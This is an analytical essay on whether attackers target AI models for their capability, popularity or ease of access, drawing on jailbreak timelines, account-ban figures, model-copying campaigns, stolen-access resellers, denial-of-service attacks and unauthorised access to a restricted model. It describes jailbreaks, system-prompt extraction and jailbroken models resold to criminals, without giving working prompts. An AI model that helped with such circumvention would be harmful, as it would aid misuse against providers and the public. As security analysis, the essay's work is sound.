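ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across its products in September 2026. If one user in a thousand had tried an attack in a given week at both dates, the number of attackers would have risen from 100,000 to 1.2 million. The models also became much more capable over those years, so capability and attacks would have risen together even though the average user was no more likely to attack. To show that capability draws attacks, researchers would have to find that attacks grew by more than this roughly twelvefold increase, or use a comparison that doesn't depend on the number of users.

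### Fairer comparisons

Dividing the number of attacks by the number of users corrects for growth, but the mix of users can change too. Suppose a new chatbot starts with a million users, mostly enthusiasts, and 2 per cent of them try to break its rules. A year later it has 10 million users, and 0.5 per cent of them try. The number of attackers has risen from 20,000 to 50,000 while the rate has fallen by three quarters, and the model's capability caused neither change.

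Comparing two models from one provider on the same day holds monitoring and news constant. However, people who pay extra for the stronger model may differ from those who don't.

A third option is to compare attacks before and after a release. Publicity around the release may also increase attacks, so this works best alongside a model that hasn't changed. If attempts rose from 20 to 35 per 10,000 conversations when a provider replaced its model, and from 20 to 28 on a rival's unchanged model over the same period, general excitement about AI might explain 8 of the 15 extra attempts. The other 7 could be due to the new model's capability or just its novelty.

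Anthropic could have made several such comparisons in the summer of 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone while its older models stayed available. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter. Subscribers could use it within their normal allowance until 7 July, and then had to pay for it separately.

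Figures for attempted attacks on the older models during the suspension could show whether people who wanted to attack Fable 5 would attack a weaker model instead. Figures from before and after the filter changed on 1 July could show how attackers respond to stronger safeguards on the same model, and figures from before and after the change on 7 July could show how they respond to price. Anthropic's account of the episode includes none of these figures.

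### Banned accounts

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans every six months. The totals first appeared in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which Anthropic updated in January and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Change from previous period |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | Not available |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | Down 37% |
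| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | Up 110% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | Up 686% |

Bans fell in the first half of 2025, even though Anthropic released stronger models in that period, including Claude 4 in May. They then rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods. The rate per user would have stayed the same only if Claude's user base had also grown nearly eightfold in about six months.

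Anthropic gives no user numbers with its ban counts. The closest figure is in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If that means 200 to 900 million users, the 11.4 million bans equal 1.3 to 5.7 per cent of that number. But the phrase may include people who could have used the model and didn't, and there is no comparable figure for the earlier periods, so the ban counts can't show whether the rate per user has changed.

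The number of bans can also far exceed the number of attackers, because a few operators can run many accounts. Anthropic reported that one network reselling access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries where it isn't available, and some of them may have no harmful purpose. It had listed this reason by January 2026, so a change in the published rules doesn't explain the later jump in bans, though stricter enforcement might.

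Anthropic may also be banning more people by mistake. The number of bans it reversed equalled about 4 per cent of the number of appeals in late 2024, and about 11 per cent in early 2026. Hacking probably accounts for only a small share of all bans. Anthropic's researchers studied 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026, while the company banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in six months of that year.

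### Forum interest compared with popularity

EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30 per cent of US internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8 per cent Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude. In the sample of criminal forum threads that Dupont and colleagues collected in 2025, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 12 Claude and 6 Gemini. As a rough comparison, Claude came up about twice as often as ChatGPT and eight times as often as Gemini, relative to its weekly audience.

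This is some evidence that popularity alone doesn't determine which models criminals discuss. But the forecast covers American consumers a year later, while the forums draw people from many countries. Claude's popularity with programmers in general may also explain some of the interest. Mentions aren't attacks, and some were complaints that Claude was hard to jailbreak.

### Copiers who followed a new model

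The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from MiniMax, which shifted nearly half of the traffic it was using to copy Claude to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Anthropic could see the change because it had found the campaign while it was still running.

The attacker and provider were the same before and after the release, so this comparison avoids many of the usual complications. Popularity is an unlikely explanation, because a company copying a model gains nothing from that model having many users. MiniMax seems to have wanted the new model's capabilities. It may have learned of the model through publicity, but a company training a competitor would have been watching for the release anyway.

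However, MiniMax redirected existing traffic, and Anthropic didn't report whether the total increased. A new model can therefore change which system people attack without producing more attacks overall. More than half the traffic stayed on older models, at least for the first day, perhaps because MiniMax needed time to move it or because the older models were good enough for some of the work. The evidence also comes from one company's records of one campaign.

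### How quickly resellers add new models

People who resell stolen access also add new models quickly. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, and Sysdig found that one reverse proxy supported it a few days later. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the programmer of a related version of the software added it the next day. Another proxy already had 55 DeepSeek keys.

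Offering another model takes little work, though, and doesn't prove that customers want it. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for practically all the use of the $30-a-month proxy, but it listed no DeepSeek keys, so its customers may not have been able to choose DeepSeek.

DeepSeek was also cheap to use legally, which gave people less reason to steal access to it. Sysdig estimated that running a model continuously for a month would cost about $7,100 for R1 and $583,200 for GPT-4. These estimates are very rough, since Sysdig got the prices from ChatGPT, but the large difference between them fits the general pattern of prices at the time. An expensive model can attract thieves because of its price as well as its ability.

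Resellers may not supply the model they advertise. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a test by the German research centre CISPA in which a service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a set of medical questions, compared with almost 84 per cent for Gemini 2.5 accessed through Google. The seller had probably substituted a cheaper model. Customers evidently want leading models by name, but some can't tell, or don't check, whether they are getting them.

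### How soon people jailbreak new models

Someone usually publishes a jailbreak for a famous model soon after its release. For about a year and a half up to August 2025, Pliny the Liberator broke nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). His public collection of jailbreaks on the software site GitHub had more than 10,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again.

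| System | Release or presentation | First known bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | By the next day |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | About four hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | One day |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Within hours |

The GPT-5 figure comes from UNU's *AI Social Engineering*. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that eleven jailbreaks from 0DIN's existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN runs a bug bounty for AI systems and sells security services, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses. Anthropic considered the jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor.

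These times are a poor measure of how many people attack a model, because they also depend on how hard it is to break. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, then

average wait for the first success = 1 ÷ (attempts per day × chance of success)

If a model faces 1,000 attempts a day, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the first success takes one day on average. The average is the same for a model that faces 100,000 attempts a day, each with a 0.001 per cent chance. A model that few people attack can therefore be breached as quickly as a much more resistant one that attracts a hundred times as many attempts.

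The four bypasses in the table also differ in kind. Kevin Liu got Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions, while 0DIN reused methods that had worked on other models. Davies points out that people can quickly post toxic answers from a new model even if it is well protected against more dangerous requests. His team needed from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the provider.

Attackers may have broken GPT-5 quickly partly because its defences were weak. UNU summarises tests by the security company SPLX in which GPT-5 failed 45 per cent of the time even with strengthened instructions. The older GPT-4o, with the same kind of protection, reached a safety score of 97 per cent. Attackers who chose GPT-5 over GPT-4o could have been attracted by its greater ability, its novelty or its weaker defences.

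Nobody keeps a similar record for obscure models, so it is hard to know whether attackers break famous ones sooner. A weak model might have gone unbroken for months because nobody was interested in attacking it, or someone might have broken it in ten minutes without reporting it.

Attackers may also hold back their best methods. dlscience argues in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* that attackers have a reason to use a good jailbreak soon, because it loses value as safeguards improve, but that it may be worth more against a more capable future model. If attackers reason this way, the release of a powerful model could bring a sudden burst of attacks prepared long before. The model's capability would have drawn those attacks, but until its release the public record would understate attackers' abilities. The argument is plausible but inherently hard to check.

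### The attacks on DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek became famous within weeks, and attackers tried to knock its service offline during the same period. The dates help to separate the release of its models from the publicity that followed:

- *26 December:* DeepSeek released V3.
- *3 or 4 January:* Large denial-of-service attacks began, according to the Chinese security company XLab.
- *20 January:* DeepSeek released R1.
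- *25 to 27 January:* The security company NSFocus detected one wave of attacks each day, as TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reports.
- *27 January:* DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Its app had just overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's list of free apps.
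- *30 January:* XLab saw over 100 times as many attack commands as in a wave two days earlier.

The last figure comes from Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). An attack command is an order to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to send traffic to a target. XLab saw at least two botnets take part on 30 January. The number of commands doesn't measure the traffic each one produced, so the attack wasn't necessarily a hundred times as large.

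Capability doesn't explain this escalation well. R1 was equally capable on 21 and 30 January, but far more people had heard of it by the end of the month. Denial of service also gives attackers no access to the model, so they can't directly use its skill at mathematics or programming.

But fame can't explain all of the attacks if XLab is right that they began more than two weeks before R1's release, when DeepSeek was known mainly to people who followed AI closely. Someone may have noticed V3 because it was unusually good for its reported cost, in which case capability mattered because it made DeepSeek better known. The attackers could equally have wanted money, acted for political reasons or disliked the company. DeepSeek did not identify the attackers or the type of attack, and a rush of genuine new users may have caused some of the disruption.

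### The people who got into Mythos

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so in April 2026 it offered the model to about 40 companies. A few outsiders gained access to it on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, but did not confirm the report.

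The group met in a private Discord chat, and one member's access as a worker for an Anthropic contractor helped them reach the model. They also guessed its location using information from an earlier data leak at the AI training company Mercor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). They didn't have to jailbreak the model because the weak point was the control over who could reach it.

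A source from the group told Bloomberg that its members were interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and had also accessed other unreleased Anthropic models.

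Mythos had very few users, so the case is evidence against reach as a general explanation for attacks. It is weaker evidence that capability draws attacks. The group didn't need such a powerful model to build a simple website, and its interest in other unreleased models suggests that much of the appeal was being first to use them. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos may have added to that appeal, but this isn't in the sources.

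Anthropic later called a successor, Mythos 5, "uniquely attractive to malicious actors" because of its hacking skills. That is a reasonable expectation, especially for states and well-funded criminals, but the known intruders don't fit it. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. He was guessing and gave no evidence of a second intrusion.

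### Attackers who prefer weaker safeguards

Some criminals seem to choose a model because it is easy to misuse. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd describes Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that openly advertises to cybercriminals and promises "no filters, no guardrails". In August 2026, the security company ThreatDown found that Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

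A month earlier, Grok had been the easiest to break of the four models in FAR.AI's tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that anyone could find some components of successful attacks on public websites in about fifteen minutes. Someone selling a criminal chatbot needs a jailbreak that works on many customers' requests, so a model like Grok is an obvious choice. But Kriminal's operators used a leading company's product rather than simply the weakest model available, which suggests that they wanted a model good enough to sell and then chose Grok for its weak safeguards.

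Other companies remove the need for a jailbreak. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports on Abliteration, a Californian start-up that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". On 31 August 2026 it released a model based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released that month by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its customers can ask for things that Claude or ChatGPT would refuse, without having to jailbreak either one. Capability still matters in this market, since Abliteration adopted a strong new model within weeks of its release.

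The Fable 5 dispute shows that jailbreaking the strongest model may give an attacker little extra. The government issued the order after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. A criminal who wanted that code would have had no reason to attack Fable 5. However, Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it wanted the order lifted. The comparison also covers only that one task.

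### Stable users and busy scanners

Data from ordinary users also provides evidence against the idea that more capable models generally draw more attacks. In the WildChat conversations, the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly constant while OpenAI updated its models. Toxicity was measured as a rate per conversation, so growth in the number of users can't by itself raise it.

This is one of the few public before-and-after comparisons that cover people who weren't chosen for being attackers. But toxicity is a weak measure, and the updates may have changed the models' safeguards more than their abilities. A stronger test would cover a change as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

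Decoy servers such as Ollure attract heavy traffic even though they have no capability, because programs can find their addresses and connect without a password.

This is almost no evidence of what a thief would choose after finding several working servers. Decoys that differed only in the model's name would be a better test, although they still couldn't separate the effect of the model's ability from that of its fame.

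### Capability, reach and access by type of attacker

The evidence points to different explanations for different attackers. Access here includes price, safeguards and whether a stranger can connect at all.

| Attackers | Closest evidence | Best explanation | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies copying a model | MiniMax's move to a new Claude model | Capability | One campaign, known only from Anthropic's records |
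| Resellers of stolen access | New models on proxies within days | Capability and high official prices | Menus may not match demand or what customers receive |
| Prominent hobbyists | Public jailbreaks within hours or days | Novelty and publicity | New models are often the most capable too |
| The group that reached Mythos | Access on the day of the announcement | Novelty, with help from an insider | The group described its own motives |
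| Ordinary users | Stable toxicity, and attempts after refusals | Reach and strict safeguards | Toxicity is a poor measure of attacks |
| Denial-of-service attackers | Escalation as DeepSeek became famous | Reach and publicity | Nobody has identified the attackers |
| Criminals who want a model's help | Jailbroken Grok and uncensored models | Access, once a model is good enough | Skilled criminals may make different choices |
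| Automated scanners | Constant traffic to decoys | Access | Scans don't reveal what the operator wants most |

Novelty could explain much of what happens around a release, though it doesn't fit neatly under capability, reach or access. A new model gives hobbyists a chance to be the first to break it, while the old one may be almost as capable and have more users. Following the attempt rate for several months after release can separate novelty from capability. If interest comes mainly from novelty, attempts should fall while the model is still the most capable available. If they stay high until a more capable model appears and then move to that one, capability is the more likely cause.
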